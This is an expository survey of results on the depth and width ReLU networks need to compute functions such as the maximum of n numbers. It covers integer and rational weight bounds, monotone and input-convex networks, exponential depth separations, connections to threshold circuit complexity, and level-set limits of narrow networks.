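The homological proof builds simplices one dimension at a time. Suppose we have built a simplex from paramids (pyramids over parallelepipeds) with a common apex. A simplex with one more corner has copies of the old one as its faces, and these determine it up to lower-dimensional terms. If we place a copy of the construction on every face, the bases of the paramids fit together into a closed surface. If parallelepipeds of one dimension more can fill this surface, the pyramids over them form the new simplex. Opposite faces of a parallelepiped are shifted copies of each other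 with opposite orientations, so a surface can be filled only if its pieces cancel when we ignore their positions. Brunck and colleagues prove that this condition is also sufficient. If the surface doesn't satisfy it, we take 2ᵏ copies of the surface, where k is the dimension of its parallelepipeds, and subtract the surface enlarged by a factor of 2 and cut into pieces of the original size. The pieces now cancel when we ignore their positions, because enlarging a k-dimensional parallelepiped by 2 gives 2ᵏ copies of the original. Enlarging a paramid by 2 only doubles its support function, so the paramids over the new surface amount to 2ᵏ − 2 copies of what we wanted. For k ≥ 2 this number is nonzero, so we can divide by it.

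### How large the networks are

The theorem fixes the number of hidden layers but says little about their width. In the direct construction, there are n choices of v, (n − 1)! orders and 2ⁿ⁻² combinations of conditions, for a total of n! · 2ⁿ⁻² paramids:

| Numbers compared | Paramids |
|---|---|
| 3 | 12 |
| 4 | 96 |
| 5 | 960 |
| 6 | 11,520 |
| 12 | about 490 billion |

Some of these coincide, as the small triangles did for n = 3. But the count covers only the top level of the induction. The lower-dimensional terms contain many maxima of up to n − 1 numbers, each of which needs its own construction. According to Zimmermann, applying this recursion gives a second layer whose width is 2 to a power that grows like n².

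Zimmermann's own construction avoids the recursion. He lists in advance all second-layer units that the corrections could require, and proves that some combination of them equals the maximum. The first hidden layer needs only n(n − 1)/2 + n + 1 units, nearly all of which apply ReLU to the difference of two inputs. The second layer's width is 2 to a power that grows at most like n log n. For five numbers the widths are 16 and 9,702, and for six they are 22 and 315,872. These figures count every unit, so they are not directly comparable with the 960 top-level paramids. Zimmermann also gives a formula for the output weights, but evaluating it takes too much computation to be feasible when n is large.

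Much smaller networks exist for particular cases. Myrisiotis (2026), in *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum*, needs widths of only 17 and 41 for six numbers. He places the numbers at the corners of a hexagon. The first hidden layer computes the maxima along the six edges and the six short diagonals, which connect corners two steps apart. Twelve times the overall maximum then equals twice the sum of the edge maxima plus 39 absolute values, 21 of them added and 18 subtracted. Each absolute value is of a simple combination such as

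max(x₁, x₃) − max(x₂, x₃) − max(x₃, x₄) + max(x₅, x₀),

where x₀, …, x₅ are the six numbers in order around the hexagon. A computer search found the identity, but its proof can be checked by hand. It rotates the hexagon so that the largest number is at a fixed corner, and then looks at each group of three neighbouring corners separately. Entering one number twice turns the same network into one for five numbers, so 17 and 41 units are enough there too. Nobody knows the smallest possible widths for six numbers, or whether the second hidden layer has to grow with n at all.

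*Linear-Size Neural Network Representation of Piecewise Affine Functions in ℝ²* proves that two hidden layers can compute any continuous piecewise affine function of two variables with p pieces using a number of units proportional to p. A deeper network may need far fewer units than the function has pieces. For example, 20 hidden layers with a total of 40 units can compute the twenty-fold tent map, but by the limit on pieces for networks with one input, two hidden layers would need at least 2,046 units.

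## When restricted weights or intermediate steps make depth necessary

The two-layer networks for the maximum use division, subtraction, and some units that bend where the maximum does not. A designer may not want to allow all of these, or a computer may not support them. If a rule forbids any one of these, a network of any width needs at least three hidden layers to compute the maximum of six numbers. Under each of these rules, the required depth also grows without limit as the number of inputs increases.

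### Integer weights and the parity of volumes

*Lower Bounds on the Depth of Integral ReLU Neural Networks* (Haase, Hertrich and Loho, 2023) proves that a ReLU network with integer weights needs at least ⌈log₂ n⌉ hidden layers to compute the maximum of n numbers. The bound is tight because the knockout tournament uses exactly that many hidden layers, with weights of 0, 1 or −1.

The proof translates functions into polytopes, as before. With integer weights, every corner of these polytopes has integer coordinates. The volume of such a polytope, measured in units of the smallest simplex with integer corners, is a whole number called the normalized volume. In the plane, this unit is the triangle T with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), which has area ½.

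An integer network with one hidden layer cannot compute max(0, x, y), which corresponds to the triangle T. If it could, then T + A = B for some A and B that are sums of segments with integer endpoints. A sum of such segments in the plane splits into parallelograms of whole-number area, so its normalized volume is even. But T + A splits into one copy of T and several such parallelograms, so its normalized volume is odd and it cannot equal B. For example, if A is the unit square, T + A is a pentagon of area 3.5 and normalized volume 7.

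For deeper networks, Haase and colleagues show that after k hidden layers every face of dimension 2ᵏ or more has an even normalized volume. Each layer joins pairs of polytopes into their convex hulls and then adds the results, so there are two operations to check:

- **Sums.** The sum of P and Q splits into cells, each the sum of a face of P and a face of Q. If these faces have dimensions i and j, the cell's volume is a multiple of C(i + j, i) times the volumes of both faces. If i or j is at least 2ᵏ, one of the faces has even volume. If both are smaller but i + j is at least 2ᵏ, adding i and j in binary produces a carry, and this makes C(i + j, i) even.
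- **Convex hulls.** The convex hull of P and Q splits into cells of dimension i + j + 1, each spanned by a face of P and a face of Q. The cell's volume is a multiple of the product of the faces' volumes. If its dimension is at least 2ᵏ⁺¹, then i or j is at least 2ᵏ, so the volume is even.

The maximum of 2ᵏ + 1 numbers corresponds to a simplex of dimension 2ᵏ and normalized volume 1. If we add this simplex to a polytope from a network with k hidden layers, every cell of the sum has even volume except one copy of the simplex. The total volume is odd, so k hidden layers are not enough. Computing the maximum of three numbers therefore takes two hidden layers, five numbers take three, and nine take four.

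Fractional weights can help a network compute the maximum, even though every slope of the maximum is 0 or 1. Haase and colleagues mention the intuition that such weights are useless, but warn that it is not a proof, because their argument does not exclude an integer network that computes twice the maximum. Doubling a simplex of dimension d multiplies its volume by 2ᵈ, which removes the contradiction their argument relies on. The two-layer networks build a large multiple of the maximum and then divide.

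### Which denominators two hidden layers need

Averkov, Hojny and Merkert (2025), in *On the Expressiveness of Rational ReLU Neural Networks With Bounded Depth*, extended the argument to weights of the form z/Nᵗ, where z and t are integers and N is fixed (N = 10 gives decimal fractions). If a prime p does not divide N, a network with these weights needs at least ⌈log_p n⌉ hidden layers to compute the maximum of n numbers.

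To prove this, let M be a common denominator of the weights in a network with k hidden layers. Since M · ReLU(t) = ReLU(Mt), we can multiply the weights of all k + 1 layers by M to get an integer network that computes Mᵏ⁺¹ times the maximum. The simplex for this function has a normalized volume that is a power of M, and p does not divide M. But the parity argument also works for p, so after k hidden layers, every face of dimension pᵏ has a normalized volume divisible by p. For example, with p = 3 and one hidden layer, a sum of segments in three-dimensional space splits into parallelepipeds, each with a normalized volume that is a multiple of 6.

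The bound gets weaker as p grows, because the binomial coefficients C(d, i) with 0 < i < d are all multiples of p only if d is a power of p. The best choice for decimal fractions is p = 3. Since log₃ 10 is about 2.1 and log₃ 100 is about 4.2, computing the maximum of ten numbers takes at least three hidden layers, and a hundred numbers take at least five. The upper ends of the ranges in the table come from the tournament.

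| Weights allowed | Hidden layers for 10 numbers | Hidden layers for 100 numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Integers | 4 | 7 |
| Decimal fractions | 3 to 4 | 5 to 7 |
| All fractions | 2 | 2 |

Suppose a network with two hidden layers computes the maximum of n numbers, and N is a common denominator of its weights. By the bound, any prime p that does not divide N must satisfy log_p n ≤ 2, which means p² ≥ n. So N must be divisible by every prime below √n.

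| Numbers compared | Primes that must divide N | Their product | Bits in the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2, 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 100 | 2, 3, 5, 7 | 210 | 8 |
| 1,000 | 2 to 31 | about 2 × 10¹¹ | 38 |
| 10,000 | 2 to 97 | about 2.3 × 10³⁶ | 121 |

By the prime number theorem, the product has about 1.44√n bits when n is large. A two-layer network that stores all its weights over a common denominator therefore needs on the order of √n bits of precision. The argument doesn't show that any single weight must be this complicated, because one weight could be ½ and another ⅓.

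Both constructions by Brunck and colleagues divide by multiples of the necessary primes. The direct one divides by n!, which is divisible by every prime up to n. The homological one divides by numbers of the form 2ᵏ − 2, and by Fermat's little theorem p divides 2ᵖ − 2. For a hundred numbers, the direct construction divides by 100!, which has 158 digits, while the lower bound requires only a multiple of 210.

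### Floating-point and quantized weights

Computers usually store weights as floating-point numbers, which are binary fractions. With N = 2 and p = 3, the bound is the same as for decimals, so no network with two hidden layers and floating-point weights computes the maximum of ten numbers exactly. More precision does not help, because the bound holds however large t is. Only new primes in the denominator can weaken the bound, and they do so slowly, because the smallest prime that does not divide N is at most of order ln N. Averkov and colleagues therefore obtain a lower bound of order ln n / ln ln N for every N.

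Quantization replaces the weights with low-precision numbers to save memory and time. A common scheme stores each weight as a small integer times a scale factor shared by its layer. Multiplying ReLU's input by a positive factor multiplies its output by the same factor, so if the scale factors are positive, such a network computes an integer network's function times the product S of all the scale factors. If S is 1/6, the volume argument no longer rules out two hidden layers for ten numbers. But if the hardware stores the scale factors in floating point, all the weights are binary fractions again.

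These limits apply to exact computation on all real inputs. If the inputs are whole numbers from 0 to 255, one hidden layer with integer weights is enough. The sum x₁ + 256x₂ + 256²x₃ + … has a different value for each combination of inputs, and a piecewise linear function of this sum, with a corner at every whole number, can take any whole-number values we choose. For n inputs, the layer needs about 256ⁿ units. Approximation can take far fewer units. Averkov and colleagues cite a result by Safran and others that networks with two hidden layers, integer weights and width n(n + 1) can approximate the maximum of n numbers with an average squared error as small as desired.

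### Networks that cannot subtract

A monotone ReLU network has no negative weights, although its biases may be negative. An input-convex network allows negative weights only on connections from the inputs, including skip connections to later layers. Its output is always a convex function of the inputs, which makes it easier to find the input that gives the lowest output.

*On the Depth of Monotone ReLU Neural Networks and ICNNs* (Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues, 2025) proves that a monotone ReLU network cannot compute even the maximum of two numbers, at any depth. Raising an input can switch units on but never off, so the output's slope with respect to any input cannot fall. But the slope of max(x, y) with respect to x falls from 1 to 0 when x stays at 1 and y rises from 0 to 2. Monotone ReLU networks also cannot approximate the maximum arbitrarily well, since every such network has an average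 error above the same positive constant on the unit square.

The condition on slopes does not fully describe what these networks can compute. The function

max(ReLU(x) + ReLU(y), x + y + z)

is convex, and raising an input never lowers its value or any of its slopes, but no monotone ReLU network computes it. Other functions are possible but need many layers. The largest of 0, z, z + y and z + y + x equals ReLU(z + ReLU(y + ReLU(x))). With n inputs, a monotone network needs exactly n hidden layers for the function that follows this pattern.

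The difficulty with the maximum comes from ReLU, which compares a value only with zero. If each unit can take the maximum of several weighted sums, a monotone network can compute max(x, y) with one unit. Hertrich and Loho prove in *Neural Networks and (Virtual) Extended Formulations* (2024) that, with such units, any monotone function computed by an input-convex network can also be computed by a monotone network of the same size.

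Input-convex ReLU networks can compute every convex piecewise linear function, but Bakaev and colleagues show that they need exactly n − 1 hidden layers to compute the maximum of n numbers. They can include one more number at each layer, using max(A, x) = x + ReLU(A − x), where A is the maximum so far. They cannot compare the numbers in pairs and then compare the winners, because comparing two winners B and C means computing ReLU(B − C), which puts a negative weight on a hidden value, and input-convex networks don't allow that.

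The lower bound again comes from polytopes. An input-convex network can add polytopes, rescale them and, in each hidden layer, join a single point to a polytope. If a simplex is a sum of polytopes, each of them is either a point or a scaled copy of the simplex. So some layer must have produced the simplex, up to scaling and shifting, by joining one corner to an earlier polytope. The other corners form a face of that polytope. This face is a simplex with one corner fewer, and the earlier layers can produce it by themselves. Repeating the argument removes one corner per layer, and a single corner needs no hidden layer.

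*On Minimal Depth in Neural Networks* (Valerdi, 2024) studies networks that can take the maximum of two hidden values but cannot subtract. These networks can run the tournament, and the paper proves that they cannot compute the maximum in fewer layers. The proof tracks the largest set of corners of a polytope in which every two are connected by an edge. In a simplex, this set contains every corner. If the convex hull of two polytopes has n corners that are all connected to each other, at least one of the two polytopes has at least half of those corners, also all connected. Adding polytopes cannot increase the size of the largest such set, so each layer at most doubles it.

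In four or more dimensions, there are polytopes with any number of corners in which an edge connects every pair. Consider the largest of the expressions

tx + t²y + t³z + t⁴w, for t = 1, 2, …, 1,000.

This is a convex function of four variables, and without subtraction it needs ten layers. With a million values of t it would need twenty. So no fixed depth is enough for input-convex networks to compute all convex piecewise linear functions of four variables, and Bakaev and colleagues prove the same for three. With subtraction, two hidden layers are enough for all of these functions, because a network can then cancel unwanted shapes.

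### Creases only where the maximum bends

The maximum of n inputs can bend only where two of them are equal. Each unit in the tournament can also bend only there or, in a strictly layered network, where an input is zero. Grillo, Hertrich and Loho (2025), in *Depth-Bounds for Neural Networks via the Braid Arrangement*, impose this restriction on every unit but allow any real weights, so division and subtraction are both available. They prove that the number of hidden layers needed to compute the maximum must still grow at least in proportion to log log n.

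Under this rule, every unit's function is linear wherever the order of the inputs stays the same, so its values at the 2ⁿ points with coordinates 0 and 1 determine it. (Treating zero as one more input accounts for the creases at zero.) Every such function is a combination of maxima over subsets of the inputs, and the maximum of all n inputs is not a combination of maxima of fewer. The depth needed therefore depends on how quickly layers can produce maxima of larger subsets.

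Applying ReLU to such a function usually creates a crease in a forbidden place. The rule permits applying ReLU only if the function does not change sign within any region where the order of the inputs is fixed. Grillo and colleagues use this to show that if one layer's functions are combinations of maxima of at most k inputs, the next layer's are combinations of maxima of at most k² + k. Starting from single inputs, the limit is 2 after one hidden layer, 6 after two and 42 after three, so three hidden layers cannot compute the maximum of 43 numbers under this rule.

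The true requirement may be higher, since the tournament uses six layers for 43 numbers. For five numbers, the tournament's three layers are necessary. Hertrich and others showed this with a large computer calculation, and Grillo and colleagues later found a combinatorial proof.

A crease in a forbidden place has to disappear before the output, so it may look like a wasted step. The two-layer networks show that it can save layers. One of the absolute values in the earlier network for six numbers is

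|max(x₁, x₃) − max(x₂, x₃) − max(x₃, x₄) + max(x₅, x₀)|.

When x₃ and x₀ are smaller than the other four numbers, this equals |x₁ − x₂ − x₄ + x₅|, which bends where x₁ + x₅ = x₂ + x₄. The maximum of the six numbers does not bend there, and the other terms of the sum cancel this bend.

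## How many units a missing layer costs

Two hidden layers can compute every piecewise linear function if any weights and any creases are allowed. But they may need an enormous number of units to compute a function that three much narrower layers can compute. The folded tent map is little help in estimating how many more units are needed, because its deep network gains a layer each time the number of pieces doubles. Most of the results below instead compare a network of fixed depth with one that has a single layer fewer.

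### Merging a layer that does not switch

Since a first-layer unit switches on or off only along its hyperplane, the whole first layer is affine on any region that no first-layer hyperplane crosses. There we can multiply its weights into those of the second layer. For example, the second-layer unit

ReLU(2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(y − 1) − 3)

equals ReLU(2x − 3) wherever x > 0 and y < 1. On such a region, the network computes what a network with one hidden layer fewer could compute.

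Suppose a function has many hard points, near which no network with one fewer hidden layer can match it. Each hard point must then lie on some first-layer hyperplane. If no hyperplane can pass through more than a few hard points, the first layer needs many units.

### Exponentially many hard points

In *Every Layer Counts*, Safran (2026) uses this argument to show that removing one of three hidden layers can make the number of units needed grow exponentially with the number of inputs. For every n ≥ 3, he constructs a function g of n inputs that a network with three hidden layers can compute with widths of at most Cn⁴, 2n and 1, where C is a constant. A network with two hidden layers needs at least 2ⁿ⁻¹/n units in its first layer to compute g when all inputs lie between −1 and 1. For n = 20, that is more than 26,000 units.

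The construction starts from the n-dimensional version of the pyramid,

ReLU(1 − |x₁| − … − |xₙ|).

Its hard points are the 2ⁿ⁻¹ points whose last coordinate is 0 and whose other coordinates are each 1/(n − 1) or −1/(n − 1). For n = 3, the function is positive inside an octahedron, and the hard points are the midpoints of the four edges that lie in the plane where the last coordinate is 0.

To see why these points are hard, take the plane through one of them that contains the centre and the direction of the last coordinate z. Near the point, the function on this plane is ReLU(t − |z|), where t grows towards the centre. Setting t = (u + v)/2 and z = (u − v)/2 turns this into ReLU(min(u, v)), and

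ReLU(u) + ReLU(v) − ReLU(min(u, v)) = max(0, u, v).

One hidden layer cannot match the pyramid near a hard point. If it could, adding two units would give max(0, u, v) near the origin, which one hidden layer cannot compute.

All the hard points lie on a single hyperplane, where the last coordinate is zero, so the argument so far doesn't force the first layer to be wide. Two hidden layers can compute the pyramid with only 2n + 1 units. Safran therefore moves the hard points slightly, so that no hyperplane contains more than n of them. The new function g is the pyramid evaluated at x − Δ(x), where Δ is a small displacement that stays constant near each moved point. Near each moved point, g therefore behaves exactly as the pyramid does near the original point. A first layer of w units can now cover at most wn hard points, so wn must be at least 2ⁿ⁻¹.

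A linear displacement would not work, since it would move points that share a hyperplane to points that still share one. Safran builds a suitable Δ with one hidden layer:

1. Choose on the order of n³ random subsets of the coordinates. For each subset, a zigzag function of the sum of its coordinates returns 1 at a hard point if an even number of them are negative, and −1 if an odd number are. The zigzag has flat stretches, so its value does not change near the point. It takes 2n ReLU units.
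2. Each hard point now has its own list of signs. With enough subsets, the lists of any n + 1 points are linearly independent for some choice of the subsets.
3. A matrix with small entries turns each list into a displacement. For n + 1 moved points to share a hyperplane, a certain polynomial in the entries of the matrix must be zero. None of these polynomials is zero for every matrix, so some matrix makes all of them nonzero.

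The exponential bound exceeds the size of the deeper network only when n is fairly large. With the constants in this proof, the first of the three hidden layers has about 11n⁴ units, which is less than the bound of 2ⁿ⁻¹/n once n reaches about 29. For 40 inputs, about 29 million units are enough with three hidden layers, while two hidden layers need at least 13.7 billion.

The theorem of Brunck and colleagues implies that two hidden layers can compute g, so the number of units needed to make up for the missing layer is finite, but it is at least exponential. The function g is otherwise well behaved. On the cube its values range from 0 to 1, and its slope never exceeds 2√n. The bound applies only to exact computation, so a much narrower network might still approximate g well.

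### An exponential cost at every depth

The first exponential result of this kind concerned approximation. As Safran recounts, Ronen Eldan and Ohad Shamir proved in 2016 that a network with one hidden layer may need exponentially many units to approximate a function that a network with two hidden layers of moderate width can approximate. Their function oscillates with distance from the origin and is nearly the same in every direction. A network with one hidden layer is a sum of ridge functions, each of which varies in only one direction. Eldan and Shamir used Fourier analysis to show that a small number of ridge functions cannot approximate this function. For the next ten years, nobody proved an exponential gap between two fixed numbers of hidden layers when the smaller number was two or more.

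Safran's main theorem proves one for every number of hidden layers k ≥ 1. It provides a function that k + 1 hidden layers of width at most Cn⁴ compute exactly, together with a probability distribution over the inputs. On this distribution, every network with k hidden layers and width at most

2ⁿ/(2nk)

has an average squared error of at least 1/24, whatever its weights. For 40 inputs and three hidden layers, this width is about 4.6 billion.

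The construction begins with the tent ReLU(1 − |x₁|) on the cube. Without hidden layers, the best approximation is the constant ½, with an average squared error of 1/12. Each further step adds one hidden layer that maps each of 2ⁿ tiny cubes onto the full cube, which places a small copy of the previous function in each tiny cube. The tiny cubes sit at the corners of a larger cube, after a displacement like Δ, and are so small that no hyperplane meets more than n of them.

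A first layer of w units can therefore switch on at most wn of the 2ⁿ copies. On all the others it merges into the next layer, which leaves k − 1 hidden layers to approximate the previous function. Repeating this k times shows that the error is at least

(1/12) · (1 − wn/2ⁿ)ᵏ.

If w is at most 2ⁿ/(2nk), the second factor is at least ½, so the error is at least 1/24. A network that always returns ½ has an error of 1/12, so a network within this limit, even with billions of units, can at most halve that error.

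The theorem pays for this with an exponentially large scale. To keep hyperplanes from meeting too many tiny cubes, the construction shrinks the cubes at each step by a factor of 2 to a power of order n³, and the slopes of the function grow accordingly. Stretching the inputs brings the slope back to 1 but moves all the inputs exponentially far from the origin. Safran measures this scale, for exact computation, by

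(radius of the domain) × (largest slope) ÷ (range of the function's values),

which no rescaling can change. For the function g it is at most 2n. For the ten-fold tent map it is about 1,000, and for the hierarchy with k = 2 it is again 2 to a power of order n³.

The distribution of the inputs also matters. Safran cites a result by Daniel Hsu and others showing that when inputs are spread evenly over the cube from −1 to 1, a single hidden layer of polynomial width can approximate any function of bounded slope to any fixed accuracy.

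### The maximum of many numbers

The functions above were designed to be hard. The maximum of n numbers is a simpler and more useful function, with slopes of at most 1 and only n linear pieces, so counting pieces says almost nothing about the width it needs. Safran (2026), in *A Depth Hierarchy for Computing the Maximum in ReLU Networks*, proves that the width must still grow faster than n when the number of hidden layers is small:

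| Hidden layers | Width needed | Proved for |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | at least 0.1 · n² | n ≥ 256 |
| 3 | at least 0.1 · n^(4/3) | n ≥ 65,536 |
| 4 | at least 0.1 · n^(8/7) | n ≥ about 4.3 billion |

With k hidden layers, the exponent is 1 + 1/(2ᵏ⁻¹ − 1). The bounds hold for all real weights, even if the network only has to be correct for inputs between 0 and 1.

The proof again merges the first layer, but it finds a suitable region with the help of graph theory. Take two hidden layers and 100 inputs:

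1. Shift the inputs so that the network computes the maximum near the origin. Close enough to the origin, a first-layer unit with a negative bias is always off, so we can drop it. A unit with a positive bias is always on, so two units without biases can replace it. Treating the second layer in the same way removes all biases and at most doubles the width. By scaling, the new network computes the maximum everywhere.
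2. Draw a graph with one point per input and an edge between every two points, 4,950 edges in all. For each first-layer unit that receives at least two inputs, delete the edge between the first two of them.
3. By Mantel's theorem, a graph on 100 points with more than 2,500 edges contains a triangle. If the first layer has fewer than 2,450 units, some three inputs are therefore still connected to each other. Every unit that receives two or more inputs then receives at least one from outside this triangle.
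4. Set the other 97 inputs to huge negative numbers of very different sizes, so that they cannot cancel each other. They now determine which of these units are on, whatever values between 0 and 1 the three inputs take. Units that receive only one of the three inputs do not switch either, because that input is never negative.
5. The first layer merges into the second. What remains is a network with one hidden layer that computes the maximum of three numbers, which is impossible.

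So the network without biases needs at least 2,450 first-layer units, and the original needs at least 1,225. Zimmermann's construction uses 5,051 for 100 numbers. Its first layer also grows like n² in general, so the bound on the first layer has the right order of magnitude for two hidden layers.

For more hidden layers, Turán's theorem replaces Mantel's. It implies that if the first layer has w units, with w at least n, the graph still contains a group of roughly n²/w inputs that are all connected to each other. Merging the first layer leaves a network with one fewer hidden layer that computes the maximum of this group. With three hidden layers, the remaining two need a width of order (n²/w)², so w must be at least of that order. Then w³ is at least of order n⁴, so w is at least of order n^(4/3). With four hidden layers, the remaining three need a width of order (n²/w)^(4/3), and the same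 calculation shows that w is at least of order n^(8/7).

Allowing a small error may not greatly reduce the number of units needed to compute the maximum. Safran notes that the best known networks for approximating it to any accuracy have widths of the same order, n^(1 + 1/(2ᵏ⁻¹ − 1)), and use 2k − 2 hidden layers. He takes this as a sign that the difficulty comes from the many places where one input becomes larger than another.

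### Binary inputs and exact square roots

If the inputs are bits, the merging argument loses its force, because a network only has to be correct at isolated points. Krishnan and Mossel (2026), in *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs*, obtain a bound in this setting from arithmetic. Their function assigns a prime number to each of n bits and returns the product of the square roots of the primes whose bits are 1. For three bits, the eight possible values are

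1, √2, √3, √5, √6, √10, √15 and √30.

A deep network can multiply by one square root at a time. If a is the product so far, p the next prime and x its bit, then for a large enough constant M the new product is

ReLU(a − Mx) + ReLU(√p · a − M(1 − x)).

When x = 0, the second unit is off and the sum is a. When x = 1, the first unit is off and the sum is √p · a. This takes n hidden layers of two units each, if skip connections supply each bit to the layer that uses it.

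Krishnan and Mossel prove that a network with k hidden layers of width w ≥ n can compute this function only if wᵏ⁺¹ is at least of order 2ⁿ. For a given input, each ReLU unit is either on or off, so the output is a sum over paths from an input or a bias to the output. A path contributes the product of its weights if all its units are on and its starting value is 1, and contributes zero otherwise. The products do not depend on the input, so every output is a sum of numbers from one fixed list, with one entry per path.

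The list has at most about wᵏ⁺¹ entries. If it had fewer than 2ⁿ entries, some linear combination of the 2ⁿ outputs, with rational coefficients that are not all zero, would equal zero. A theorem of Besicovitch rules this out for these square roots, so wᵏ⁺¹ must be at least about 2ⁿ. Ignoring constants, a network for 100 bits needs a width of about 10 billion with two hidden layers and about 1,000 with nine. But with n − 1 hidden layers the bound allows a constant width, so it does not show that removing a single layer greatly increases the number of units needed.

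This argument applies only to exact computation. If all the weights are rational, no network of any size can compute the function, since its outputs would be rational too. But a network of threshold units with a fixed number of layers and size polynomial in n and N can compute the first N binary digits of the product by adding the logarithms of the square roots and then approximating the exponential of the sum.

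### What would follow for threshold circuits

A threshold circuit is a network of threshold units with binary inputs. A counting argument shows that most functions of n bits need exponentially large threshold circuits, but it does not identify a single one. Proving such a bound for an explicit function is much harder. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (2026) cites a theorem by Daniel Kane and Ryan Williams about a function computable in polynomial time. With one hidden layer of threshold units, this function needs about n^1.5 units and n^2.5 connections, up to logarithmic factors. For two hidden layers and unrestricted weights, nobody has proved that any explicit function needs more than polynomially many units.

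Threshold circuits are hard to analyse even though each unit outputs only one bit, and units that output real numbers can do more. The same work shows that sigmoid units with two hidden layers can compute the parity of n bits with a number of connections proportional to n. One unit in the first layer adds up all the bits and outputs a smooth function of the sum, so each unit in the second layer needs only this number. With one hidden layer, every hidden unit has to read the bits directly, and parity needs nearly n² connections. Both results assume weights of polynomial size and a clear gap between the outputs for even and odd. In threshold circuits of any fixed depth, the number of connections needed for parity grows faster than n.

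ReLU networks can imitate threshold circuits at little cost. If z is a whole number, then

ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z)

is 1 for z ≥ 0 and 0 for z < 0, so two ReLU units can replace one threshold unit with integer weights. Krishnan and Mossel use this to explain why their function returns real numbers. Suppose someone proved that an explicit yes/no function needs more than polynomial width at every fixed depth, even for ReLU networks with weights of moderate precision. No threshold circuit of fixed depth and polynomial size could then compute that function either, which would settle a long-standing open problem.

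There is also a reason to think that familiar methods cannot settle it. In the 1990s Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich observed that most proofs about circuits rely on a property of functions that has three features:

- no function with a small circuit has it
- a sizeable share of all functions have it
- an efficient test can detect it from the function's full table of values

They called such proofs natural. A natural proof would provide a way to tell random functions from functions with small circuits. But cryptographers have constructed pseudorandom functions, which are easy to compute and which they believe no efficient test can tell from random ones. Threshold circuits with three hidden layers can compute some of these functions. If these functions are as secure as cryptographers believe, no natural proof can show that an explicit function needs more than polynomial size with three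 or more hidden layers. This limit does not apply to Krishnan and Mossel's proof, because it uses exact real outputs, which a table of zeros and ones does not contain.

Gal Vardi and Ohad Shamir showed in 2020 that the difficulty extends to approximation with real inputs. Their theorem covers well-behaved cases, in which the function is bounded, nearly all inputs lie within a polynomial distance of the origin, and the distribution is not too concentrated. Suppose that, in such a case, a ReLU network with k hidden layers needs exponentially more units than one with some larger fixed number of layers. For k ≥ 3, a similar gap would follow for threshold circuits with k − 2 hidden layers:

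| Hidden layers in the shallower ReLU network | Hidden layers in the threshold circuit | Status of the threshold problem |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | open for unrestricted weights |
| 4 | 2 | open |
| 5 or more | 3 or more | open, and out of reach of natural proofs |

Safran's hierarchy does not solve these problems, because its inputs lie exponentially far from the origin. If that distance were polynomial, with the same slope and error, Vardi and Shamir's theorem would apply and imply a result about threshold circuits. Safran suggests first trying to separate two hidden layers from three. The function g already separates them for exact computation on an ordinary cube, and as far as he knows, an approximation result for a well-behaved function would not imply any major new bound for threshold circuits.

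## Layers no wider than the input: limits on level sets and decision regions

Brunck and colleagues proved that two hidden layers of unlimited width can compute every piecewise linear function exactly. But if no hidden layer has more units than the network has inputs, the network cannot compute some simple functions, however many layers it has.

### Contours that never close

A level set of a function is the set of all inputs where the function takes a given value, like a contour line on a map. In *Deep, Skinny Neural Networks are not Universal Approximators*, Johnson (2018) considers layered networks with n ≥ 2 inputs, one output and any number of hidden layers, each with at most n units. The activation must be uniformly continuous and a uniform limit of continuous one-to-one functions, which covers ReLU and the sigmoid. Johnson proves that each connected component of each level set of such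 a network is unbounded. With two inputs, no contour line forms a closed loop, so the network cannot compute a function shaped like a hill with a summit.

The proof has four steps:

1. **Invertible layers.** Suppose every hidden layer has exactly n units, an invertible weight matrix and a one-to-one activation. The hidden layers then only deform the space, without mapping two points to the same place. The level sets of the output unit are hyperplanes, so those of the network are deformed pieces of hyperplanes. Each piece is open within its hyperplane, because the deformed space is an open set. A bounded component would also be closed and bounded there, and no non-empty subset of a hyperplane is all of these at once.
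2. **Singular weights.** If the first weight matrix is singular, the function is constant along every line in some direction, so its level sets consist of whole lines. For singular matrices in later layers, we use the fact that an arbitrarily small change of the weights makes them invertible. A layer with fewer than n units becomes a singular layer of n units if we add units with zero weights.
3. **ReLU.** For negative t, replace the value 0 by arctan(t)/m. The new activation is one-to-one and differs from ReLU by less than 1.6/m. Every network covered by the theorem is therefore a limit of networks from step 1.
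4. **Limits.** Suppose a function g has a level set, at the value c, with a bounded component C. We can enclose C in a bounded region whose boundary avoids the level set, so on this boundary g differs from c by at least some ε > 0. Now let f be a network from step 1 that stays within ε/3 of g throughout the region. The level set of f through a point of C runs off to infinity, so it crosses the boundary. At the crossing, f is still within ε/3 of c, so g is within 2ε/3 of c, which is a contradiction.

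For ReLU, Hanin and Sellke had already given a more concrete argument in *Approximating Continuous Functions by ReLU Nets of Minimal Width* (2017). The inputs at which every unit is active form a convex set, on which the function is affine. At any other input, some unit is off. If the weight matrices are invertible, we can move the input so that this unit's weighted sum falls further while the other sums in its layer stay the same, which leaves the output unchanged. This path either continues to infinity or reaches a point where a unit in an earlier layer switches off, and we can continue from there in the same way.

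### The pyramid at width two and width three

The pyramid function max(0, 1 − |x| − |y|) equals ½ along the square |x| + |y| = ½. Because this square is a closed curve, no ReLU network of width 2 can compute the function at any depth.

Such networks cannot even approximate the pyramid well. The network's level set through the origin must cross the larger square |x| + |y| = 1, so the network has the same output at the origin and at some point of that square. The pyramid is 1 at the origin and 0 on the square, so the network's error is at least ½ at one of the two points, and its maximum error is no smaller than that of a network that always returns ½.

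A network of width 2 can apply the tent map to x ten times and ignore y. The resulting function has 1,024 linear pieces for x between 0 and 1, while the pyramid has only five, so a shortage of pieces does not explain why such a network cannot compute the pyramid. However, the level sets of the tent-map function are all made of whole lines.

With width 3, three hidden layers are enough:

- The first layer computes a = ReLU(x), b = ReLU(−x) and c = ReLU(y + 1).
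- The second computes d = ReLU(a + b), e = ReLU(c − 1) and f = ReLU(1 − c).
- The third computes ReLU(1 − d − e − f).

Here d is |x|. If y ≥ −1, then c − 1 equals y, so e + f is |y|. For smaller y, e + f stays at 1 and the output is 0, which is still correct.

### Linked rings

Narrow networks have limits that level sets do not capture. For example, Johnson's theorem does not rule out a function that is negative on one of two interlocking rings in three-dimensional space and positive on the other. The region around one ring can have an arm that extends to infinity without touching the other ring, which makes the region's boundary unbounded.

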